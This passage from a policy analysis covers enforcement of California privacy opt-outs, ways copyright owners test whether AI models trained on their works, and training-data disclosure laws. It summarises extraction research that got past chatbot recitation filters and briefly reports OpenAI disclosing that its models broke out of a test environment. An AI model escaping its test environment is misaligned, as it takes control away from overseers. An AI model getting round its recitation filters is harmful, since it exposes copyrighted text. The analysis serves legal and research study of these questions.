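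That result is better evidence that the apps were unprepared than that their developers were at fault, since developers had little reason to check for a signal that no ordinary Android phone sends. Zimmeck and colleagues maintain that the legal duty still applies. California's legislature passed a bill to require the setting in phone operating systems, but the governor vetoed it, arguing that developers should address such design questions before regulators do. A later law will require browsers to offer the setting from January 2027 but does not cover phone operating systems.

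### The webXray audit

The most widely reported test came from webXray, a company whose founder, Timothy Libert, led cookie policy at Google until 2023. In March 2026 it loaded 7,634 websites popular in California, once with GPC and once without. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*, 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the signal. webXray found that Google set 86% as many advertising cookies with GPC on as with it off, compared with 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft.

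The audit also shows how this happens. Google's server receives the line `Sec-GPC: 1` and replies with an instruction to store an advertising cookie. The tracking code that Meta gives other companies for their websites never checks for the signal.

All three companies rejected the findings. Google told KQED (*What Is the Point of California’s Privacy Laws*) that the audit misunderstood its products and that it honours opt-outs "provided by advertisers and publishers", which leaves websites to pass on a visitor's choice. Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. Meta replied that GPC "restricts how data is shared, not collected", and that it requires advertisers to send it only data they have the right to share.

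The replies dispute what the cookies prove, not whether they appeared. This objection has some merit, because the CCPA restricts selling and sharing, and a cookie alone proves neither. Microsoft could in principle set one and never use it for targeted advertising. The cookie that webXray singled out is a one-year advertising tracker, which makes the operational explanation less convincing, but only Microsoft's internal records could show what happened to the data.

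webXray also has a commercial interest in finding violations. It markets its tool to litigators, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes, and KQED reports that it searches for privacy violations on behalf of law firms preparing class actions. That is a reason to be careful with its legal conclusions. Its cookie counts are easier to trust, because the companies or anyone else can repeat the test with an ordinary copy of Chrome.

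### What the state has done about it

California's attorney general announced the first settlement under the CCPA on 24 August 2022, in which the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million (Arnold & Porter, *Sephora Fined $1.2 Million in California AG's First CCPA Settlement*, 2022). The case came from a sweep of more than 100 online retailers (Hunton, *First CCPA Enforcement Action Settlement Announced by California AG*). The attorney general alleged that Sephora had hidden its sale of customers' data, had failed to process GPC requests, and had not fixed these problems within the 30 days that the law then allowed. This grace period weakened the incentive to comply, since a company could ignore GPC requests until it received a complaint and then correct the fault without paying.

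Disney's settlement of 11 February 2026 was larger, at $2.75 million, a record under the Act at the time (Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement*, 2026). It grew out of a 2024 sweep of streaming services, according to Data Protection Report's *Partial compliance is noncompliance* (2026), so about two years passed between the inspection and the penalty. According to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, Disney applied the opt-out only to the device that sent the GPC signal, when it should have covered all of the user's devices. A researcher testing a single browser would probably have recorded Disney as compliant.

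In September 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation and wrote to businesses that appeared to be ignoring opt-outs. The agency and California's attorney general both enforce the CCPA.

Since 1 January 2026, a website in California must also show visitors whether it has processed their signal. The agency included this in its first draft of the rules in 2022 but weakened "should display" to "may display" in the final version. In an experiment with 775 people, Charatan and Birrell found that participants who saw such a notice were more aware of whether a site sold their data, although only a prominent notice made a significant difference. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, complains that many cookie banners confirm the opt-out in the most confusing way possible. The notice is also only the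 website's own account of what it did, so a company with a fault like Raptive's could display it in good faith and be wrong.

In August 2026 the agency voted unanimously to start writing more detailed rules. Alston & Bird's *California Privacy Regulators Signal Increased Scrutiny of Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026) expects the proposal to name GPC as a valid signal and to clarify that a site should process an opt-out before it sells or shares any data. That would address advertising code that loads before the privacy check. The proposal should also explain when a signal from one browser has to cover the same person's other identifiers, a problem similar to the one at Disney.

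### A deletion service run by the state

California itself built the opt-out tool for data brokers, companies that buy and sell information about people. The state's privacy agency opened the Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform on 1 January 2026 under the Delete Act. A resident files one request there, and it goes to every registered broker. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the requests, look for matches in their records, delete the data unless an exception applies, and report the results through the platform, repeating the process every 45 days. By the agency's August meeting, about 450,000 Californians had filed requests and more than 600 brokers had registered, according to Alston & Bird.

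The platform prevents disputes over whether someone made a valid request. The state has it on file, so a registered broker can't claim that the request was in the wrong format or went to the wrong web page.

It is harder to check whether the broker then deletes the data than whether a website obeys GPC, because the deletion happens in the broker's own database. A broker could report that it found no match, and the person who asked could not verify this. The Delete Act therefore requires an independent audit of every broker every three years, starting in 2028. Under the proposed rules, auditors would examine system logs, deletion records and the methods brokers use to match names. The August figures show that people want the service, but not how much data the brokers have deleted, because the first 45-day cycle was still under way.

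### Why visible breaches went unpunished

webXray estimated that the websites in its audit could owe $5.8 billion. It took the average of six public penalties for opt-out failures, about $1.39 million, and multiplied it by the 4,170 sites that had set advertising cookies despite the signal. The six penalties themselves, from Sephora in 2022 to three cases in early 2026, came to $8.3 million. Divided among 4,170 sites, that is about $2,000 each.

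Six cases for 4,170 sites is about one in 700. The comparison is rough, since some of those cookies may be lawful and the six companies' sites may not be in the sample. But it suggests why easy detection has deterred so little, because in Becker's formula deterrence depends on the chance of a penalty.

The amounts are small too. The law sets a fine of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 per intentional violation. Disney's record settlement equals the lower fine for 1,100 violations, though its streaming services have millions of customers.

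There are so few cases partly because officials still have work to do after someone spots a cookie. They have to show that the Act covers the company and that data was sold or shared. They also have to decide who is responsible, because a typical page involves a publisher, a supplier of consent software and several advertising networks. Google and Meta both pointed to the websites that use their code. Those websites often rely on consent software, and webXray found that all 11 products it examined sometimes let advertising cookies through, so a publisher that has paid for such software may still be breaking the law.

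The two state bodies that do this work have limited resources. The privacy agency's proposed budget for 2026–27 is about $19.7 million, which must also pay for rulemaking, audits and the deletion platform. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reported that the agency's director had no comment on webXray's audit findings but appreciated the attention to opt-out rights. The state's justice department invited the public to report possible violations through its website.

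Regulators could bring more websites into compliance on the same budget by choosing different targets. Hausladen and colleagues recommend concentrating on big publishers, which tend to use the same privacy code on all their sites. Raptive's correction fixed 192 sites at once, without a fine. Advertising networks reach even more sites. webXray found Google's trackers on 77% of the sites it scanned, yet none of the six penalties in its calculation was against an advertising network. All six were against companies that sell goods or run websites and apps. A ruling on whether Google's own servers must honor the signal could change more websites than hundreds of settlements like Sephora's.

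## Finding out whether a work was used in training

A photographer who has opted out in a valid format still has to find out whether AI companies respected the choice. A crawler downloads a picture, or a company gets a copy from somewhere else. Engineers then filter the collection and train the model on what remains. The photographer can see some of the downloads and can query the finished model, but the filtering and training happen inside the company.

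### What a server log records

A photographer's server log records each visitor's internet address and declared name. Suppose it shows that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, downloaded a picture that the photographer had opted out of text and data mining. This is useful evidence because in the EU the download is itself a copy, and the copyright exception for text and data mining doesn't permit it after an opt-out. The log doesn't show that a model was trained on the picture, since the company may have discarded it before training.

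The entry may also be false, because any program can call itself GPTBot. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, attribute some apparent violations by normally compliant crawlers to other programs using the crawlers' names. The photographer can check the entry by comparing the visitor's IP address with the list OpenAI publishes for its crawlers.

Disguise in the other direction, as an ordinary reader, is harder to deal with. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied the programs that AI services send out to read a page while answering a user's question. They put a unique code in every web address they asked about, so they could recognise each request whatever name it carried. They counted 8,286 requests from xAI that were labelled as coming from an ordinary browser on a Mac. These came from 7,774 internet addresses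 in about 1,260 networks. Without the coded addresses, a site owner would have seen what looked like thousands of unconnected readers.

Some copies never appear in the log, because the company bought a dataset, used Common Crawl or found the picture on someone else's blog. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a way to expose one such route in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed every visitor different facts, so that one crawler might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. Then they asked 18 chatbots about these people and companies. Ten of the chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and several of those chatbots belong to companies with no publicly known link to the search engine. A site owner who had blocked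 every known AI crawler but allowed search engines would still have supplied these chatbots.

The method works because chatbots look up pages and repeat what they find. Training leaves such clear traces much less often, so nobody has yet mapped the supply of training data this way.

Filtering is the least visible stage. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice describes its filtering method in documents for the AI Office. In *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) object that this relies entirely on trust, because no tool can confirm that the filter removed what the company says it did. By their account, the AI Office would check only after someone reported an infringement, but a photographer who can't tell whether the filter missed their work has nothing to report.

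### How well crawlers obey robots.txt

In the largest controlled test, Kim and colleagues at Duke University made the robots.txt file on one busy university website stricter every two weeks in early 2025 and watched what the crawlers did. The last version banned most crawlers from the whole site. A crawler that obeyed it would fetch only robots.txt, so the researchers scored each crawler by the share of its requests that went to that file.

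| Crawler | Company | Promised to obey? | Score under the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

The training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic did well here, which agrees with a smaller study by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025). According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that study, seven AI crawlers visited the test site, and the six whose owners had promised to respect robots.txt did so. The owner of the seventh, Bytespider, had made no such promise.

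On average, crawlers obeyed the strictest rules least, scoring 31% when robots.txt allowed one folder and banned the rest, and 26% under the full ban. GPTBot was an exception, scoring only 30% under the partial ban. Across all types of crawler, 15 of 47 never requested robots.txt during the full ban. The low scores are less certain than the high ones because an impostor's visits count against the crawler whose name it used. All the results come from a single site, and the table excludes crawlers that gave no recognisable name.

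The programs that fetch pages to answer a user's question follow different rules from training crawlers. In autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's fetcher reads robots.txt. They saw no request for the file from OpenAI's fetcher, and none they could attribute to xAI's. Their test sites allowed every crawler, so no fetcher broke a ban. But OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a person has asked for the page. An owner who sees an OpenAI program ignore the file therefore needs to check which program it was before concluding that the company broke its promise about training.

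### The 0.15% figure

Abu-Fadel reports a count by ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI traffic for publishers, that makes the big companies look much worse. Over 30 days, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt.

A crawler doesn't need to read the file again before every page, so we can't conclude that the crawlers ignored it 99.85% of the time. A crawler stores a copy, and Google's standard, which other crawlers often follow, is to refresh that copy every 24 hours. If each of the four companies ran one crawler on 50 sites and refreshed the file daily, that would take 4 × 50 × 30 = 6,000 requests over 30 days, or 0.0006% of a billion. Refreshing it every hour would take 144,000 requests, or about 0.014%. The reported share amounts to 1.5 million requests, about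 ten times as many as hourly checks would need.

Anthropic's fetcher is a smaller example of the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that it kept a site's robots.txt file for about an hour, and that 99.9% of its page requests came within an hour of a request for that file. On a busy site, such a program could read thousands of pages each time it requested robots.txt.

The figure doesn't prove that crawlers follow robots.txt either. Companies run several crawlers on many machines, which multiplies the requests for robots.txt, and an average across four companies could include one crawler that never requests the file. To detect a crawler that violates robots.txt, a publisher has to look for requests for forbidden pages made after the crawler has had time to fetch the file.

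### Testing a model for a single work

When the logs don't show whether a work was used, the photographer or novelist can test the finished model with membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text or picture was in the training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to predict material they have trained on slightly better than similar material they haven't.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of n tokens, the tester computes the model's average error, called the loss:

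loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

A low loss on a text suggests that the model was trained on it, but the text may just be easy to predict, as a standard legal notice would be. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) describes a way to account for this. The tester trains many comparison models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the suspect model resembles.

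These tests perform poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) evaluated several versions on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. In most settings they barely beat guessing, because large models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, and an unused text often shares many phrases with used ones. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) applied the more computationally intensive method, which uses comparison models. In realistic conditions, it could pick the used text out of a pair less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could hardly repeat even that on a commercial model, because the method requires training many similar models and seeing probabilities that companies seldom reveal.

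Earlier studies had reported much better results, but many of them had compared texts that differed in more than whether they were used in training. The popular benchmark WikiMIA took its used texts from Wikipedia pages created before 2017 and its unused texts from pages about events since 2023. A test can separate these by dates and names alone, without measuring anything about the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) wrote simple classifiers that had no access to the model being tested, and these beat the best membership tests on eight published benchmarks.

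The same flaw could easily appear in a lawsuit. If a newspaper compares its old articles with articles it published after the model was finished, the model may predict the text of the old ones more accurately even if it was never trained on that newspaper.

### Testing a whole collection

A test too weak to show whether a single work was used in training may be strong enough for a collection of thousands. Suppose a test picks the used text out of a pair 52% of the time. It would be useless for a single novel, but over 10,000 independent pairs it would pick correctly about 5,200 times, four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from guessing.

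Dataset inference uses this principle. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) ask the owner for two sets of texts, a published set that the developer may have used and a comparable unpublished set. They combine many membership scores to test whether the published set is more familiar to the model overall. On parts of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, the method identified the used sets with no false positives. But the researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, a threshold expected to flag about one unused set in ten by chance.

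The second set is also hard to find. A picture agency may have unpublished photographs from the same shoots, which would serve well. But a newspaper prints nearly everything it finishes, so it has little unpublished work to use. A novelist's drafts are rougher than the published book, so a model might predict the book more accurately than the drafts even if it was not trained on the book.

### Planting text in advance

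An owner can create a fair comparison by preparing before the work is crawled. The owner generates 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random to publish within the work, and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the work has a one in 1,000 chance of assigning the published sentence a higher probability than all the others. This false positive rate holds for any model because the owner chose the sentence at random. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) recommends such tests. It argues that nobody can measure the false positive rate of ordinary membership inference on a commercial model without an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the work.

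A planted sentence usually needs many repetitions before a model learns it. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid invented passages in documents used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could detect long passages repeated 1,000 times, and even then imperfectly. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for random strings of characters already in the training data of BLOOM, a much larger model, and reported that 90 occurrences were enough for reliable detection.

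*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) presents a detection method that does not require text to be repeated in the training data. The method produces several rewordings of each document in a collection, publishes one and keeps the rest private. It detected collections that a model had been trained on only once and that made up less than 0.001% of its training data.

Developers routinely delete repeated passages from training data, which also removes repeated traps. Rewording is harder to filter out, but poets will not want software to reword their poems. None of these methods helps owners whose works were already online before they thought of using one.

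### Making the model recite

Extraction gives the most convincing evidence. The tester gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. If a model that was not trained on the passage predicted each token correctly half the time, it would get 50 in a row right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so a long and distinctive match is almost never a coincidence.

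A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) applied this to books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, the research behind the finding that Llama 3.1 can reproduce chapters of *Harry Potter*. They split each book into overlapping passages, gave the model 50 tokens from each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability was at least one half for 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each token. Only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim* met the same threshold. It is a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time.

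Commercial chatbots have filters against recitation, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book almost verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

Extraction favours famous works because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. It is even less likely to help a photographer. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion. From these 175 million images, they recovered about 100 near-copies of training pictures. A model's failure to reproduce a photograph is therefore not evidence that the photograph was missing from its training data.

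Even if a chatbot recites a passage perfectly, that doesn't show where the developer got the text. If the chatbot can search the web, it may have just fetched the passage. The tester has to turn search off, or use a version of the model without it, before the answer can be evidence about what the model was trained on.

### How much a flagged work proves

Suppose a membership test detects 20% of the works that a developer used and wrongly flags 1% of those it didn't. Suppose also that the developer used one in ten of the works in question. Out of 1,000 works, 100 were used, and the test flags 20 of them. Of the 900 unused works, it flags 9. The chance that a flagged work was really used is

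20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 69%.

That might seem enough in a civil case where the claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, but the result depends heavily on the share of works used, which outsiders don't know. If the developer used one work in a hundred, the chance that the work was used would drop to about 17%. If it used one in ten but the false positive rate were 0.1%, the chance would rise to about 96%.

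Someone who runs the test on a million unused works will get 10,000 false alarms, and the owner of each flagged work will have a result that looks like proof. In the first example, 80 of the 100 owners whose works the developer did use will get a negative result. That result is only weak evidence that a work was not used, since it lowers the chance of use from 10% to about 8%.

Evidence from other sources can raise the starting probability that a work was used in training. If the photographer's log records a visit from a training crawler, a picture that tests positive is much more likely to have been used than a randomly chosen picture that tests positive. An owner is therefore better off testing a few works with some sign of copying than scanning a whole archive.

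### Like Company v Google

A lack of proof has already affected the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It complained that Google had used its articles to train the models behind Gemini, and that Gemini had reproduced them in answers to users between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

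On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions, which he considered hypothetical for two reasons. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there was no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles to train Gemini. He also thought that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. Better proof alone might therefore not have changed his advice.

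On the other half of the case, by contrast, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that the chatbot has presumably used the articles to answer users' queries, and advises the judges to rule on that. Anyone can ask Gemini a question and compare the answer with an article. The publisher could see this alleged use of its work but not the alleged use in training, and only the visible use looks likely to get a ruling.

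Google benefited from this difference at the hearing. A judge asked whether Google accepted that a chatbot might repeat text it had memorised. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported that Google's lawyer conceded that nobody can rule this out completely, but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced specific articles. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

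Szpunar nevertheless set out how he would answer the training questions if the Court took them up. He thinks the text and data mining exception generally permits copying for training, which contradicts the Munich court's narrower reading in GEMA v OpenAI. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source.

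The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are still deliberating. If they follow it, national courts will still lack a binding answer on whether Article 4 covers training, because the publisher that raised the question couldn't show that there had been any training it could challenge.

### Ordering the developer to disclose

The developer usually has better evidence than any outside test could provide, so one legal answer is to make it hand that evidence over. Under Article 6 of the EU's 2004 Enforcement Directive, a court can already order a party to produce evidence in its control, with protection for confidential information. But the claimant must first have presented "reasonably available evidence sufficient to support its claims". A publisher with a log entry or an article that the model recited may meet that requirement, but a photographer with only a suspicion probably won't.

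American courts let claimants demand far more disclosure. In Bartz v Anthropic, disclosure revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, a count that no test on the finished model could have produced. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. The settlement concerned the pirated downloads, since the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the decisive evidence was about how Anthropic had obtained the books.

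Disclosure still depends on how thoroughly the developer searches its own records. In a case over magazines, Meta disclosed only nine issues from a 17-year period as training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used so few. The judge's doubt may lead to a better search. But the judge was relying on common sense about what an AI company would collect, and nobody in the courtroom could check the number independently.

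The process is also slow and expensive. In The New York Times's case against OpenAI, the newspaper's side spent more than 150 hours searching training data on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased some of the search results. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate. Few photographers could afford even one search of this kind, let alone repeat it as a large newspaper can.

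Some American legislators have tried to let copyright owners find out whether their work was used in training without a full lawsuit. California's Assembly Bill 412 would have required developers to document copyrighted training material and let owners ask about it, but Kyrychenko and colleagues note that the legislature didn't adopt it. In Congress, the proposed TRAIN Act would let owners get a subpoena for a developer's training records from a court clerk if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work.

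### Presuming that the developer used the work

European proposals go further and centre on a presumption of use, under which a court treats a work as training material unless the developer shows otherwise. In 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, drafted a resolution under which developers that failed to meet their transparency duties would face a presumption they couldn't rebut. The resolution Parliament adopted in March 2026 favoured a rebuttable presumption, but the resolution has no legal force.

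A bill that Laure Darcos and other French senators introduced in December 2025 would require courts to presume that an AI provider had used a protected work as soon as some indication made this plausible. The indication could come from the system's development, deployment or output, and the provider could then present evidence that it had not used the work.

The main argument for such rules is that the burden of proof should fall on whoever has the records. Patent law already works this way in some cases. An inventor who has patented a manufacturing process can't look inside a rival's factory, much as the photographer can't look inside an AI company. Under Article 34 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, courts can require the rival to prove that it made an identical product by a different process. One permitted condition is that the patent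 owner has made reasonable efforts to find out which process the rival used and failed.

A presumption would also give developers a reason to keep detailed records of their training data, because a missing record would count against them. At present, a missing record helps them by making claims harder to prove.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study financed by Meta, lists the rebuttable presumption among the major barriers to data access that the EU's opt-out system has so far avoided. Biga estimates that this system preserves €942 billion of potential extra European output by 2035. But that figure compares the opt-out with a duty to license every work beforehand, so it doesn't measure what a presumption would cost. Biga also points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces. This protects a publisher whose articles turn up in a chatbot's answers, but not a photographer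 whose picture helped to train a generator that never reproduces it.

The stronger objection is that honest developers often lack proof too, as Scharrenberg and Sun observed. A company may have found the same photograph under another file name, or deleted the raw collection years ago. A presumption that is rebuttable in law could be impossible for such a company to rebut in practice. Small developers would have the most trouble paying for the records and lawyers needed to answer claims.

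How serious this is depends on what evidence triggers the presumption. If a positive membership test were enough, the test in the earlier example would create 10,000 unfounded presumptions for every million unused works. A log entry from a verified training crawler, or a long passage recited with web search turned off, would wrongly implicate far fewer companies. The French bill lets judges decide which indications are sufficient, so much would depend on whether they understood the error rates.

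A presumption of use also addresses only whether the work was used. The developer could still argue that the owner never validly opted out, in which case Article 4 may have permitted the copying. The photographer would no longer need to show what happened inside the company, but under the Hamburg court's approach would still need a dated record of the opt-out.

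## Duties to publish training-data summaries, audits and risk reports

Legislators who can't look inside AI companies often require them to publish documents about their practices. The EU's AI Act and a California law called AB 2013 require summaries of training data, New York City requires audits of hiring software, and California's SB 53 requires plans for managing catastrophic risks. A photographer has no reliable test for whether a model was trained on a particular picture, so a published summary might seem an easier way to find out.

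If the law clearly requires a company to publish a training-data summary, audit or risk report, an outsider can notice within minutes that it is missing. Omissions from a published document are harder to spot, and a false statement about the company's own data may be impossible to spot from outside.

### Does the document exist?

SB 53 lets the largest AI developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to publish and follow them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers in four categories: cyber offence, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (AI systems escaping human control). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 and promised in it to assign each new model a tier from one to three in every category.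 Each tier calls for different precautions.

That September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. The reports OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. Anyone can check this by reading the reports, without access to the models.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation of our approach", and had given Astra that document's highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, it covers at most three of the four promised categories. The missing one matters because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

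Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI assigned the tiers privately. But the public reports don't contain them, so the dispute is about what OpenAI had to publish. The attorney general can start on that question by comparing two public documents.

An earlier complaint was harder to judge because the promise was unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as a high cyber risk, and the Midas Project said that this classification required extra safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's answer that the safeguards were necessary only if the cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability.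 An outsider with every published document still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had been obliged to apply the safeguards.

### Missing audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has the same problem on a larger scale. It applies to software that scores or screens job applicants, or employees up for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates have received notice. An independent auditor must compare how the software treats men and women and different racial groups.

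About five months later, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers in a study titled *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The 95% of employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only when software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule a different conclusion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their use of software meets this definition.

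Suppose two retailers buy the same program for ranking job applicants. One gives the ranking more weight than the interview, and the other weights them equally. Only the first has to publish an audit, even though applicants see the same online form at both.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public finds no document and can't tell whether the law required one. An employer without a visible audit may not use such software, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that it doesn't apply. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or posting the audit where few people will look. Researchers therefore can't calculate how many employers fail to comply, although they can count those that do.

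Employers also have a reason to interpret the law in their own favour. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit with poor results would help the person suing.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published up to early November 2024. Their search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register and employers put the audits in different parts of their websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

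One recommendation is a public register run by the enforcing agency. This would save researchers much of the search for audits, but employers that believe the law doesn't cover them would still file nothing. Requiring every sizeable employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software would remove most of the ambiguity, because failing to file would itself be a breach. False statements would still be hard to detect, but they would give investigators something to test.

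### Is a training-data summary complete?

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires general-purpose AI providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites but sets no standard format. The two laws ask for the following:

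| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | A broad range for each type of content | The number of data points, as a range |
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets, and a general description of others | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Web scraping | Names of crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | No separate field |
| Copyright | Whether the company licensed data, and how it respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes copyrighted works, and whether the company bought or licensed it |
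| Personal data | Whether the company used data from its own users | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Synthetic data | Whether the company used it, and which models produced it | Whether the company used it |
| Processing | Measures against illegal content | Cleaning and other changes to the data |

Even if a company filled in every field honestly, the photographer would not know whether it used the picture. If the company scraped 20 million domains, its list under the EU template would include two million of them, and a photographer's small site would almost certainly be among the 18 million left out. The newspaper that bought the picture might appear on the list, but that would show only that the company collected something from the newspaper. The photographer would learn even less from a disclosure under AB 2013, since nearly any large collection of web pages includes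 copyrighted works.

The EU's domain list is more useful to a large publisher. A newspaper that finds its own domain on the list knows which company to approach about a licence, and may have a better chance of persuading a court to order further disclosure.

The first summaries under AB 2013 were mostly short. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted one. OpenAI listed broad categories such as publicly available data, data from partners and data from users. Google covered all its generative AI services in one brief statement that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic published the most detailed summary and tried to address every item in the law, but even that summary was not specific enough to help an individual copyright holder.

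Shen and colleagues argue that such laws rest on three fallacies. The one that applies here, which they call the "specification gap," is that legislators name a goal but require a disclosure that can't achieve it. AB 2013 attracted supporters who wanted to inform consumers, reduce bias, protect workers' data and ease copyright disputes, and a single general summary had to serve all these goals.

An owner who wants to learn whether a company trained on a particular work needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a service that takes a text or picture and returns yes or no. They found no law that requires one. Its builders would also have to decide what counts as the same work, since a simple search for matching runs of words would miss a paraphrase or a translation. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models reproduced passages word for word although the training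 data contained none of the passages' word sequences. A developer whose data included only altered versions of a novel could truthfully answer "no" even if its model reproduced the original.

### Trade secrets

Developers object that detailed summaries would reveal how they build their models. While California's legislature was considering AB 2013, lobbyists warned that it would expose trade secrets and hinder competition. The legislature responded by weakening the bill, replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowing general ranges for the number of data points.

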